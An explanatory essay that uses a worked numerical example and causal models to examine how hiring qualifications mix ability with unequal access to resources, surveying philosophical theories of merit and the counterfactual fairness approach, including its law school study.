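# Job qualifications, merit and unequal access to resources: what hiring data measure and how causal models represent it

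## The question and the concepts it needs

Employers rarely know in advance how well an applicant would do a job, so they rank applicants by degrees, test scores, years of experience and references. A *qualification variable* is any such recorded feature that a hiring rule treats as a sign of fitness for the job. Ability affects which qualifications a person has, and so does *access to resources*, meaning the schooling, money, contacts, information and earlier chances the person had for acquiring or displaying them. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to distinguish the two and to say what follows for *merit*, meaning whatever about an applicant morally ought to count in the hiring decision.

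Take two applicants, Ana and Ben, who both score 5 on an employer's test. Let the score be

Q = T + 2R,

where T is the skill a person owes to talent and practice, and R is 1 for someone with good access to resources and 0 for anyone else. Ana has T = 5 and R = 0. Ben has T = 3 and R = 1. Suppose also that access follows group membership exactly, so that R = A, where A is 1 for members of the majority group and 0 for everyone else. Real groups are never this tidy, but the tidy case is enough to produce the difficulty.

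The facts so far don't determine how well Ana or Ben would do the job. Ben may have used his access to attend a good school, where he learned things he will use at work. His two extra points would then count toward job performance, P, as much as any of Ana's, and P would equal Q. Or he may have used it to hire a coach who taught him only the tricks of this particular test, in which case P would equal T.

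| | T | R | Score Q | Performance if access built skill | Performance if access only improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Someone with Ana's T and Ben's access | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use the running example of an employer who makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or whose qualifications pass a threshold. They note in a footnote that whether ignoring group membership and hiring on qualifications alone would fix this rule depends on whether the qualification variable measures only what is morally relevant or also reflects different levels of access to resources.

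### Skill differences and measurement differences

The person in the last row has Ana's talent and practice but Ben's access, and scores two points more than Ana. If access built skill, that person would also do the job better than Ana by the same two points. The gap would then be a *skill difference*, meaning that unequal access left Ana less able to do the job. If access only improved the score, the two would do the job equally well. The gap would then be a *measurement difference*, a gap in a recorded qualification between people who are equally able to do the job.

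Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe a case close to each. The first is a measurement difference. The SAT, an American college admissions test, overstates the college potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates it for students who cannot. In the second case, an investment bank denies women the professional opportunities their male colleagues get. The women end up with smaller portfolios and fewer responsibilities, so when a senior post comes up the men have stronger records, which presumably reflect some real skill. A better test would fix the first problem but not the second, because an accurate test would still show the gap.

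Many real cases are probably mixtures. We can write performance as P = T + kR, with k between 0 and 2. Access only built skill if k = 2 and only improved the score if k = 0. At k = 1, the person in the last row outscores Ana by two points and outperforms her by one. Much of the empirical dispute over degrees and test scores is in effect about the size of k.

### Why the hiring record fits both versions

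Suppose an employer makes an offer to anyone who scores 6 or more, and a researcher obtains the employer's complete file, with the group, score and outcome of every applicant. The file lists Ana as a minority applicant and Ben as a majority applicant, each with a score of 5 and no offer. Performance does not affect these entries, so they are the same whichever version is true, and the researcher could not tell the versions apart even with data on a million more applicants.

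Performance records would provide limited help. Of two employees hired with equal scores, the one from the minority group should outperform the other by two points if access only improved the score, but they should perform alike if access built skill. However, a firm has such records only for the people it hired, and a supervisor's rating is another recorded measure that may have the same defect as the test.

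The 2 in the score equation is also an assumption. Access follows group membership exactly, so the file contains no majority applicants without good access and no minority applicants with it. If majority applicants score two points higher on average, access may add two points while average T is equal across the groups. The average scores would be the same if access added nothing and average T were two points higher in the majority.

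Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a framework around this gap between what an employer wants to know and what it has on file. The construct space contains the features on which one would like to base a decision, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job in their hiring example, and the observed space contains the features one can record, such as years of experience at a similar job. Nobody observes the construct space, so reasoning about it requires assumptions about either the people in it or how it maps to the observed space.

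One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people barely changes from construct to record. Friedler and colleagues call the largest change across all pairs of people distortion, and the assumption requires it to be very small, such as 0.01. With performance as the construct, distortion is zero if access built skill. If access only improved the score, Ana and Ben have identical records but differ by two points in performance, so distortion is 2. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same abilities in the construct space. Anyone who accepts it must attribute an average gap between the groups' records to measurement.

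Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, point out that the slogan can mean either that the groups have equal innate potential or that they have equal realized abilities by the time they apply. A person can believe the first claim and deny the second, and someone who thinks that schools differ a great deal in quality probably should. Hertweck and colleagues use "life's bias" for whatever makes people of equal potential differ in ability, and "measurement bias" for whatever makes people of equal ability differ in measured ability. These terms correspond closely to skill difference and measurement difference, though T is not quite innate potential, since it includes practice. Their definition of life's bias leaves open whether it is unjust, which needs a separate argument.

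### The example as a causal model

A *structural causal model* makes these assumptions explicit. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable's value in terms of its causes and of unobserved *background factors*. For Ana and Ben the equations are:

- A := U₁
- R := A
- T := U₂
- Q := T + 2R
- P := T + 2R if access built skill, or P := T if it only improved the score

The sign := means that the variables on the right cause the variable on the left, not the reverse. The background factors U₁ and U₂ stand for everything that put a person in one group or the other and gave that person a certain amount of talent and practice. The model does not explain them. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) treats each full setting of the background factors as one individual. Ana has U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 5, and Ben has U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 3.

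The last line is P := T + 2R rather than P := Q because a test score records skill but does not produce it. The two equations give the same numbers, but under P := Q a clerical error in someone's score would change how well that person works.

A *causal graph* shows the same model with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from A to R, from R to Q, from T to both Q and P, and from Q to the employer's offer. The two versions of the story differ only in the arrow from R to P, which is present if access built skill.

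A *mediator* is a variable on a causal path between two others. Access mediates between group membership and the score, and the score mediates between access and the offer. An employer who never looks at group membership can therefore still hire the groups at different rates, because A affects the offer through R and Q. If A is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination, it matters a great deal whether that path is discriminatory. We can't tell from the path alone, since it is the same in both versions.

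### Counterfactuals in three steps

A *counterfactual* is an answer to a question like "Would Ana have got an offer if she had had good access to resources?" The model gives one in three steps.

1. Infer the background factors. Ana belongs to the minority and scored 5, so her T must be 5.
2. Change something. Replace the equation R := A with R := 1, and leave Ana's T alone.
3. Recompute. Her score becomes 5 + 2 = 7, which is above the bar of 6, so she gets the offer.

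Her performance would rise to 7 if access builds skill and stay at 5 if it does not. The same steps with R := 0 lower Ben's score to 3. These results depend on the equations. If access had added half a point, Ana's score would have been 5.5, and the answer would have been no.

An *interventional counterfactual*, the kind just computed, sets a variable's value directly, overriding its causal equation, and keeps the background factors fixed. A *backtracking counterfactual* changes the background factors instead, with every causal equation intact.

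The choice between these readings can change the answer to a question such as what would have been true of Ana had she scored 7. On the interventional reading, someone overwrites her score, her T and R stay the same, and she performs at 5 in either version. On the backtracking reading, T + 2R must equal 7, so either Ana has T = 7, or she has T = 5 and good access, which in this model means that she belongs to the majority. If access only improves the score, she performs at 7 in the first case and at 5 in the second. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the first general formal account of backtracking counterfactuals and includes a three-variable example in which backtracking also gives no unique answer. The interventional answer for one variable in that example is 3, while backtracking allows 3, 3.5, 4 and infinitely many other values, depending on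 which background factors account for the change.

Someone therefore has to decide which background factors may change. According to *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026), the modeler must make that choice, because data on what happened do not generally determine which alternative background belongs with a person's actual one. The choice matters a lot in Ana's case because, if the modeler holds her group membership fixed, she could reach a 7 only through more talent or practice.

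Work on hiring uses both kinds. Counterfactual fairness uses the interventional kind. It requires a person's prediction to be the same as it would have been with a different protected attribute. Bynum and colleagues instead keep group membership fixed and vary an opportunity set, the changeable variables that an analyst picks to represent a person's opportunity.

### What caused the score, and which causes may count

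Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that anyone who measures discrimination must first say what makes two people equally qualified, and that the result depends on the answer. Ana and Ben are equally qualified by score. They are also equally qualified by performance if access built skill, but Ana is more qualified if it did not. Ana is more qualified by T in either case.

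Bohren and colleagues illustrate the point with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which came before the US Supreme Court in 1970. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance to transfer, so a study that compared them would have found no disparity. But the diploma had no bearing on whether an employee could do the jobs, and among employees who could do them, Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in secondary education. A comparison of equally able employees therefore shows a disparity in the chance to transfer.

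What caused the score and which of its causes may count toward merit are separate questions. Data can help answer the first, given assumptions like the ones above, but the second depends on a theory of merit, and those theories disagree.

Suppose the employer has one job left and must pick Ana or Ben. A person who thinks the job should go to whoever will do it best needs to know whether access only improved the score, in which case the answer is Ana, or built skill, in which case the two tie. A person who thinks nobody should gain from better access picks Ana either way, and no performance record would change that. Someone else may regard talent as another *circumstance*, an influence on Ana's prospects for which she is not responsible. That person will want to know how much of her 5 came from practice, but T does not separate practice from talent.

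## Philosophical arguments about what counts as merit

If access built skill, Ana and Ben tie, so comparing them is a poor test of theories that disagree about whether the origin of a skill matters. Comparing Ana with the third person in the earlier table, here called Cara, is a better test. Cara has Ana's talent and practice but Ben's access, so if access built skill, her two-point lead over Ana in performance comes entirely from access.

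### Judging present ability only

*Formal equality of opportunity* requires an employer to consider every applicant and offer the job to whoever is best qualified now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* associates the ideal with the slogan "careers open to talents" and with opposition to guild privileges and nepotism. If access built skill, the ideal requires the employer to choose Cara over Ana, regardless of where Cara's two extra points came from.

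An employer who trusts the score may still violate formal equality. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that formal equality requires a test to be equally accurate for different groups, even if its markers don't know who belongs to which group. Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher who defends meritocracy, makes a similar argument in The Inequality Podcast's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026). If evaluators unconsciously mark down Black applicants' résumés, he says, adding points to those applications helps to achieve selection by merit. Two extra points for Ana would likewise correct an error if access to resources raised scores without building skill. If access did build skill, the extra points would give Ana the same score as Cara, who would do the job better, and formal equality would rule out the adjustment.

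*The Foundation of Meritocracy* (Mulligan 2018) argues that employers should hire the best-qualified applicant mainly because that person deserves the job. Mulligan compares hiring with punishment. A court may punish people only for what they themselves did, and the punishment must fit the crime. Similarly, he argues, an employer must choose someone based on facts about that person, and those facts must bear on the job. An employer who hires a weaker candidate because diversity improves everyone's work breaks the first condition, since the choice is based partly on other people's performance. Mulligan also accepts the philosopher George Sher's argument that people who prepare for a career are shaping who they become, and that an employer who ignores what they have made of themselves takes away some of that control.

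The first condition is a problem for Cara. In one of Mulligan's examples, Daisy beats Myrtle to a place at Yale because she is the stronger applicant, and she is stronger because her rich parents sent her to an elite school. Part of the basis for her admission is therefore a fact about her parents, which weakens her claim to deserve it. Mulligan concludes that desert itself requires equal opportunity. He argues that inequality weakens a claim without cancelling it, so people can still deserve things even if opportunities are never fully equal. In his view, someone who overcomes a disadvantage and wins on merit surely deserves to win.

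Mulligan's rule for hiring forbids discrimination on any ground irrelevant to merit, so Cara seems to get the job even though her claim to deserve it is weaker than her performance suggests. Mulligan does allow other kinds of desert to break a tie. For example, the postal service could pick an applicant who volunteered in a soup kitchen over an equally able one who spent the summer at the beach. If Ana and Ben tie, Ana's reaching the same level with less help would presumably count in her favor.

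### The case from efficiency

The other common defense is that hiring the best people produces more. Mulligan notes in *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action* that the owner of a widget factory will generally make the most money by hiring whoever is best at making widgets. Parr and Theofilopoulou, in *Against Credentialism*, describe the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's version, which does not depend on anyone's profits. In it, people choose a hiring rule without knowing their own talents. They can't tell which rule would favor them as job seekers, but as customers they all want good service at low cost, so they choose the rule that gives jobs to the best performers. On this argument, Cara gets the job over Ana, and Cara's good schooling is irrelevant.

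The most efficient hire is not always the best-qualified applicant, however. The philosopher Norman Daniels imagined Jill, who is better than Jack at both of two jobs, A and B. Suppose Jill would produce 10 in A or 9 in B, and Jack would produce 8 in A or 3 in B. Total output is 13 if Jill gets A and Jack gets B, and 17 if they swap. If both want A, the efficient choice is to give it to Jack, who is less qualified. Prejudice can also make it efficient to reject the best applicant. Mulligan gives the example of Matt, a Black applicant who is the best widget maker available but whose racist co-workers would sabotage his work. An employer who cares only about output has a reason to reject Matt, but Mulligan says he deserves the job anyway.

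An employer who wants the most output will also treat group membership as information. In the model of noisy hiring signals that Mulligan uses, an applicant's expected ability is

(1 − γ)μ + γθ,

where θ is the ability that the CV indicates, μ is the average ability in the applicant's group, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of CVs from that group. Suppose μ is 4 in both groups and two applicants have CVs that indicate 8. If γ is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, their expected abilities are 7.2 and 6, and the employer prefers the first applicant purely because of group membership. With Ana and Ben this kind of reasoning can favor the minority applicant. If access only improved the score, and the employer knows that, Ben's group membership reveals that two of his five points are worthless.

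Defenders of formal equality can limit which gains count toward merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia says an application has merit to the extent that hiring the person would advance the enterprise's morally legitimate aims without wrongful discrimination. This definition protects Matt. But efficiency does not justify the limit, so anyone who adopts the definition is relying on a separate view about discrimination.

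### The warrior society and Rawls

Bernard Williams makes the best-known case against stopping at formal equality in *The Idea of Equality*. As Arif Khan and colleagues retell it, any child in one society may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The rules are fair and the judges make no mistakes, yet it seems wrong to say that the other children had an equal opportunity. A Pomona College handout on the essay explains that if a society distributes important goods according to merit, everyone should have the same realistic chance to develop the talents that merit those goods.

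A defender of formal equality can answer that the society still needs strong warriors, and that the remedy is to feed the other children. This is a good defense of choosing warriors by strength, but anyone who gives it accepts Williams's point that a fair contest is not enough for equal opportunity.

It also leaves out what happens after the contest, although winning one contest often helps people to win the next. Arif Khan and colleagues call this the "after" problem, and the unequal upbringing the "before" problem. Suppose that Ana and Ben tie with 5 points each for skill, and a coin toss gives Ben the job. If a year of experience adds a point to his score, he will beat Ana on merit next time, by 6 to 5. Anderson uses the phrase "discrimination laundering" for a similar process, in which earlier discrimination creates a difference in qualifications that employers may then act on.

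John Rawls's *fair equality of opportunity* is meant to address the "before" problem. It keeps open competition and adds that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their family or class. Mulligan (2023) points out in *Notes to Meritocracy* that Rawls explained the principle only briefly. Most readers take it as a call to cancel social advantages. Taylor (2009) lists policies that might serve the principle in *Rawlsian Affirmative Action*, including inheritance taxes and public funding for education.

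If T roughly represents talent and willingness, Ana and Cara should have had the same prospects, and Ben's should have been worse. With good access for everyone, Ana would score 7 and Ben would still score 5. The actual tie between Ana and Ben therefore results from an injustice, whether access built skill or only improved the score.

On Taylor's reading of Rawls, formal equality comes first in a just society, and nobody may trade it away for fairer prospects. Taylor suggests that the reason is self-respect, because a society that assigns positions by race or sex marks some of its citizens as inferior. In an unjust society this priority can relax for a time. The state may then offer disadvantaged groups special training, financial support or apprenticeships before they apply for jobs, so Ana could get coaching. Quotas and bonus points in the selection itself remain almost always unacceptable,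 including two points added to Ana's score to put her ahead of a more able applicant.

Rawls's principle is about upbringing, but computer scientists have often read it as a rule for employers. According to Arif Khan and colleagues, these computer scientists take Rawls to require that the selection itself reward only talent and motivation. They then assume that both are equally distributed across groups, so they test fairness by checking whether groups have equal success rates.

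The family poses a more basic difficulty, because as long as parents raise their own children, equally talented children will have somewhat different prospects. Taylor notes that Rawls accepted this and did not think it a sufficient reason to abolish the family. A society can therefore approach the principle but probably never fully satisfy it.

### If talent is also luck

*Luck egalitarianism* is the view that people's outcomes should reflect only their responsible choices, not "brute luck" such as a rich family or a natural gift. People choose neither their talents nor their parents, so it is hard to see why a theory that corrects for one kind of luck should not correct for the other. Luck egalitarianism goes beyond fair equality much as fair equality goes beyond formal equality. *Why Not Socialism?*, by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, describes a similar progression through three forms of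 equal opportunity, each of which removes the obstacles the previous form removed and one more.

To apply the view to Ana and Ben, we have to divide T into talent and practice. Suppose Ana got 4 of her 5 points from talent and 1 from practice, while Ben got 1 of his 3 points from talent and 2 from practice. Ben then has the stronger claim, even if access only improved his score and he would do the job much worse. If Ana instead got 4 of her points from practice, she has the stronger claim. The employer's records would look the same in both cases.

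Mulligan objects that luck egalitarianism overlooks some injustices. He imagines a firm's best employee, whose sex life outside work offends the owners. She knew they might deny her a promotion because of it, and they do. Mulligan says this is plainly unjust, but that luck egalitarians can't call it unjust because she took the risk knowingly. They can reply that she chose how to live but did not choose to work for prejudiced owners. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how far the bad consequences of a choice count as part of the choice.

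His other objection, about talent, is that natural traits partly make people who they are, so respecting people requires letting those traits influence what they achieve. He therefore allows inherited intelligence and personality to count, but not family wealth or the part of intelligence that comes from a person's environment. He adds that this matches common intuitions, a claim that surveys would have to test. On his view, T would be mostly Ana's own, apart from whatever part of her practice other people made possible.

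### The child of the circus family

Luck egalitarians need to separate effort from circumstance, and Arif Khan and colleagues argue that nobody can do this within one person. Their example is a child born into a circus family. The child's birth and talent for acrobatics are luck, but the child also chooses to practice. The family notices and provides more coaching, and the child responds by practicing harder. Khan and colleagues say the adult acrobat's success is due to both circumstance and the acrobat's own work.

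Suppose skill equals hours of daily practice multiplied by the quality of coaching, and ordinary coaching has quality 1. The circus child practices for 3 hours a day with coaching of quality 2 and reaches a skill of 6.

| | Hours | Coaching | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the circus family | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Ordinary coaching, same hours | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary coaching, and less encouragement to practice | 2 | 1 | 2 |
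| Circus coaching, no practice | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The better coaching accounts for 3 points of skill if the hours stay the same, and for 4 if the child would have practiced less without it. Practice seems to account for all 6, since there would be no skill without it. These amounts add up to more than 6, so they cannot be shares of the total. Ana's score was easy to divide only because access is a separate term in the equation Q = T + 2R, added to everything else.

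The example therefore supports the claim that a skill need not divide into a part due to effort and a part due to circumstance, though it doesn't show that the two can't be compared. Someone who knows the equation can calculate exactly what this child would have achieved with ordinary coaching and the same 3 hours. But the equation doesn't determine who should get credit for the third hour, which the family inspired the child to work. The economist John Roemer avoids dividing each person's skill this way by ranking people only against others in similar circumstances.

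Arif Khan and colleagues also doubt that the acrobat's advantage is unfair. Farmers' children often become good farmers, and this takes few opportunities away from anyone else. They argue that circumstances become a problem when they help or hinder people in almost every field. Ana's lack of access would be minor if it mattered only to this employer, but poor schooling usually counts against a person with many employers.

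### Being qualified enough

The positions so far define merit differently, but under most of them an employer may pick the applicant who has the most of it. Carey, in *Justice in Hiring* (2024), argues that employers should usually hold a lottery among all sufficiently qualified applicants. Carey reasons that work is by far the easiest way for most people to develop skills, contribute to society and win recognition, so each applicant has a strong claim to a chance at it.

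For Carey, "sufficiently qualified" is partly a moral notion. An employer sets the threshold at the point where an applicant's interest in having a chance outweighs the added cost or risk of hiring someone less able. Carey argues that because the threshold already accounts for the employer's legitimate interests, those interests can't also justify ranking the applicants above it.

Carey responds to objections the top applicant might raise to the lottery. The top applicant may not have worked harder than the others, and if the employer announced the lottery beforehand, it has not broken a promise to her. The lottery satisfies Sher's point about agency because the threshold already recognizes what applicants have made of themselves, and the job would also help the other applicants exercise their agency in future. An employer might say that preferring the best applicant protects it from hiring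 someone incompetent by mistake, and Carey replies that it can set a higher threshold. Carey would use regulation to deal with rivals that keep hiring the best. Carey allows exceptions, such as a fashion company's lead designer, or heart surgeons if small differences in skill lead to deaths.

Suppose the threshold is a performance of 4. If access built skill, Ana, Ben and Cara each have a one-in-three chance in the lottery. If access only improved the score, Ben performs at 3 and doesn't qualify. The employer therefore still needs to know what the score measures. Carey also lets employers favor members of groups that injustice has kept out of a profession, so Ana might get the job without a lottery.

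The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of formal equality rules out such a lottery whenever an employer can feasibly tell who would do the job better. A lottery also creates no additional jobs, since one person is hired either way. If the applicants have an equal interest in the job, Cara's better performance seems a good reason to choose her. Carey's emphasis on timing suggests a reply. How soon people find work matters, and if every employer ranks applicants the same way, the same people will always wait longest. This reply is more convincing for car sales, where small differences in skill may matter little, than for jobs in which they matter a great deal.

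### Degrees as job requirements

Parr and Theofilopoulou accept more of the usual view but object to one practice, *credentialism*, which is hiring or promoting people on the basis of their educational qualifications. They argue that credentialism can be wrongful discrimination against people without degrees, even when a degree predicts performance.

The arguments about what counts as merit begin with minimum height rules for police officers. Greece required 1.70 meters and Hong Kong 1.63, which suggests that neither figure was essential to police work. The rules followed the height of the average man and excluded many women for no good reason. Similarly, many employers in marketing, sales and consulting require a degree in any subject and then teach new staff what they need to know.

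An employer may defend requiring degrees because they save time in screening and indicate self-discipline. Parr and Theofilopoulou answer with the example of Amy, who needs special software to do a job because of a disability. Rejecting her is cheaper than buying the software, but if the cost is modest, most people would say the employer should buy it. Saving money therefore does not always justify excluding someone. Similarly, if a few months of supervision would bring Ana up to Cara's level, the employer should perhaps redesign the job to include it. The employer need not put her through medical school, because the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit.

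Unlike having a disability, going to university is a choice. Parr and Theofilopoulou reply that this choice is often not free enough to hold against anyone. A poor student may sensibly refuse to take on a large debt, and even where tuition is free, living costs and weaker schools remain obstacles. This reply is persuasive for Ana, who was not responsible for her lack of access. It is less persuasive for someone who had Cara's advantages but simply preferred not to study, although Parr and Theofilopoulou deny that their case depends on unequal access to education.

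### When customers' reactions count

Some qualifications, called *reaction qualifications*, consist in how other people respond to someone. A salesperson has one if customers like buying from them. *Merit and Reaction Qualifications* (Wisniewska, 2024) discusses the problem these create for selection by merit. In one of its cases, a shoe store's customers are racist, so a white applicant would sell more shoes than a Black one. If merit means selling shoes, the white applicant seems to have more merit.

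The usual solution is to ignore reactions when there are weighty moral reasons to do so. Wisniewska thinks this condemns too much. In another of her cases, a record label signs the more attractive of two equally good singers because audiences will prefer her. Wisniewska says that judging people by their looks may well be unjust, but that the procedure is fair because people widely understand looks to be part of a pop singer's job.

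Her own test has two parts. The first, transparency, requires that applicants be able to foresee what will count so that they can prepare for it, which they can if employers follow the common understanding of what the job involves. The second, non-discrimination, holds that a reaction confers no merit if using it would violate the community's widely shared norms against discrimination. The singer's looks pass the first part, but the salesperson's race fails it, since nobody thinks of race as part of selling shoes.

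The common understanding of a job may itself be prejudiced. Her second condition is meant to address this, but it also depends on what a community accepts, so it protects people less where a prejudice is widespread.

Contacts are a harder case because they are useful and unequally distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two applicants to a law firm. One is the better lawyer, and the other has wealthy friends who would bring in business. Its definition of merit allows the firm to hire the second. Wisniewska's test might allow this too, if lawyers expect firms to care about clients. If Ben's access consisted of such friends, and they were worth as much to the firm as two points of skill, he would tie with Ana, though she is the better lawyer. Mulligan opposes letting people get ahead because of who they know, so he would presumably choose Ana.

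### Who owes the remedy

Suppose the state gave Ana a poor school and Cara a good one, and an employer now hires Cara because she is better at the job. Ana has a complaint, but it isn't obvious that the employer should answer it.

In Mulligan's meritocracy, the state intervenes a great deal in childhood, through education, health care and high inheritance taxes. It intervenes much less among adults, where its main economic task is to stop employers from discriminating on grounds other than merit. Arif Khan and colleagues add that a functioning workplace needs people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. By the time someone applies, it is too late to provide a better childhood. They think universities have more reason than employers to invest in promising applicants, because a university shares the cost of developing a student's skills with the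 student, whereas a company pays the whole cost of training its staff.

This division of labor depends on the state doing its part. Otherwise, each employer can act correctly while Ana falls further behind with every contest. That gives employers some reason to help, especially when helping is easy. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a law firm that hires only certified paralegals but chooses among them by lottery, which gives more people a chance to gain experience without lowering the standard.

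Employers also cause some of these gaps. If the gap between Ana and Cara is only a measurement difference, the employer's test is at fault. In other cases the skill difference is real, but the employer produced it. No Black firefighter qualified for promotion after a 2003 exam in New Haven, Connecticut. The city refused to certify the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters sued and won. Mulligan considers a variation in which the Black firefighters really were less qualified because extra duties had left them no time to study, and he concludes that the white firefighters would not deserve their promotions. If the city assigned those duties, it can hardly blame the skill difference on an earlier injustice by somebody else.

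If the state failed to give Ana the schooling it owed her, it could still compensate her through an employer by paying for the months of training that would bring her up to Cara's level. The employer would then lose little by hiring her, and the party at fault would bear the cost. Parr and Theofilopoulou leave open whether the employer, the state or the successful applicant should pay for more inclusive jobs.

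## Models that ask what would happen if the applicant belonged to another group

An employer may accept that Ana's lack of access was unfair and still not know how to change the hiring rule. One well-known test that computer scientists have proposed for hiring rules is to work out what the rule would have decided about Ana if she had belonged to the majority. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) formally defined this test in *Counterfactual Fairness*.

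### The definition, applied to Ana

Let Ŷ be the prediction or decision, A the protected attribute, X the rest of the person's record, and U the background factors. A predictor satisfies *counterfactual fairness* if, for every record x, all groups a and a′, and every value y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means that we set group membership to a′ and recompute everything that depends on it. Both sides of the equation describe the same actual person, who has record x and belongs to group a. The definition uses probabilities because a record often fits several values of the background factors.

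Only one value of T, 5, fits Ana's record. Setting A = 1 also gives her good access, which raises her score to 7, as before, and puts her above the employer's bar of 6. The employer rejects Ana but would have hired her if she had belonged to the majority, so a rule that uses Q fails the test.

A rule that uses only T, such as hiring everyone with a T of at least 4, passes. No arrow runs from A to T, so the rule would hire Ana and reject Ben whichever group they belonged to. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly.

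Employers have no record of T, but this one can calculate it as Q − 2A if the model is right. A fair rule therefore has to use group membership as well as the score. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an example from car insurance, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by color alone overcharges members of that race. If the insurer fits a linear model to both color and race, the race term cancels the overcharge.

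*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), by a co-author of the original paper, describes another way to build a fair rule, which is to combine the scores a person would get in each group. With equal weights, Ana gets (5 + 7)/2 = 6 and Ben gets (3 + 5)/2 = 4, although both actually scored 5.

The test applies to each person separately. Suppose that switching everyone's group would get half of the rejected applicants hired and an equal number of the hired applicants rejected. The average effect of group membership would be zero, even though the decision about each of these people depended on their group. Kusner and colleagues give this kind of case as their reason for not relying on averages.

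### Real skill gets no special treatment

None of these calculations used performance, P. If access built skill, Q measures performance exactly, but a rule that uses Q still fails counterfactual fairness. The rule that uses T still passes, and it ranks Ana the same as Cara, who would do the job two points better. Counterfactual fairness therefore treats differences in skill and differences in measurement alike, whereas formal equality of opportunity corrects only differences in measurement.

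In one example from Kusner and colleagues, a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. Qualified people find work unless they belong to a certain group and meet a prejudiced employer, and people without work default more often. A bank that predicted defaults perfectly would refuse loans to some people because employers had discriminated against them. Kusner and colleagues intend counterfactual fairness to forbid this and to require the bank to rely on factors the prejudice did not affect, such as qualifications.

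Counterfactual fairness does not rule out every advantage that comes from unequal access to resources. If group membership has no effect on parental wealth, a rule can favor a majority applicant with rich parents over one with poor parents because of better schooling and still be counterfactually fair. The definition would even allow an employer to use the race of an applicant's mother if the analyst had protected only the applicant's own race. Kusner and colleagues answer that the analyst should normally protect both. Silva adds that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgment that no automated procedure should make.

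### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on Law School Admission Council survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted students' first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex affect all these grades and scores, so a fair predictor could not use any recorded score directly.

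They built two causal models to avoid this problem. In the first, a hidden variable called knowledge affects all three results. Race and sex also affect the results, but the model has no arrow from either one to knowledge. The predictor "Fair K" uses only an estimate of each student's knowledge. The second model splits each result into a part that depends on race and sex and a remainder that does not. The predictor "Fair Add" uses the remainders of the GPA and the LSAT.

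| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical prediction error, was about 5 percent higher for Fair Add than for the full model and about 6 percent higher for Fair K. Leaving out only race and sex raised it by about 2 percent. But these figures measure how well each predictor matched first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe are themselves biased, so some of the lost accuracy may just be a failure to reproduce that bias.

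Each fair predictor also makes a strong assumption. Fair Add attributes the whole average gap between groups to race and sex, so if majority applicants in Ana's example had a higher average T for some unrelated reason, it would subtract that difference too. Fair K assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, which is close to what Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

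To check the full and unaware predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the knowledge model was true and used it to generate students with their actual race and sex and with altered ones. The predicted grades shifted when race changed, though less for the unaware predictor. They barely shifted when sex changed, because the fitted model gave sex very little effect on GPA and LSAT scores. This test could not have shown Fair K to be unfair, because it assumed Fair K's own model was true. Kusner and colleagues defend that as normal practice for a new method. The study therefore measured a loss of accuracy but assumed how race affects test scores. Bynum and colleagues later reused the data for a backtracking model.

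### Which paths an employer may defend

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of group membership on a decision, but people often think some influences are acceptable. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley accepted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's.

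Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use the Berkeley admissions case to introduce *resolving variables*. A variable is resolving if group membership affects it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, Berkeley's admissions show unresolved discrimination only if sex affects them by a path that bypasses department choice, such as a direct arrow from sex to admission.

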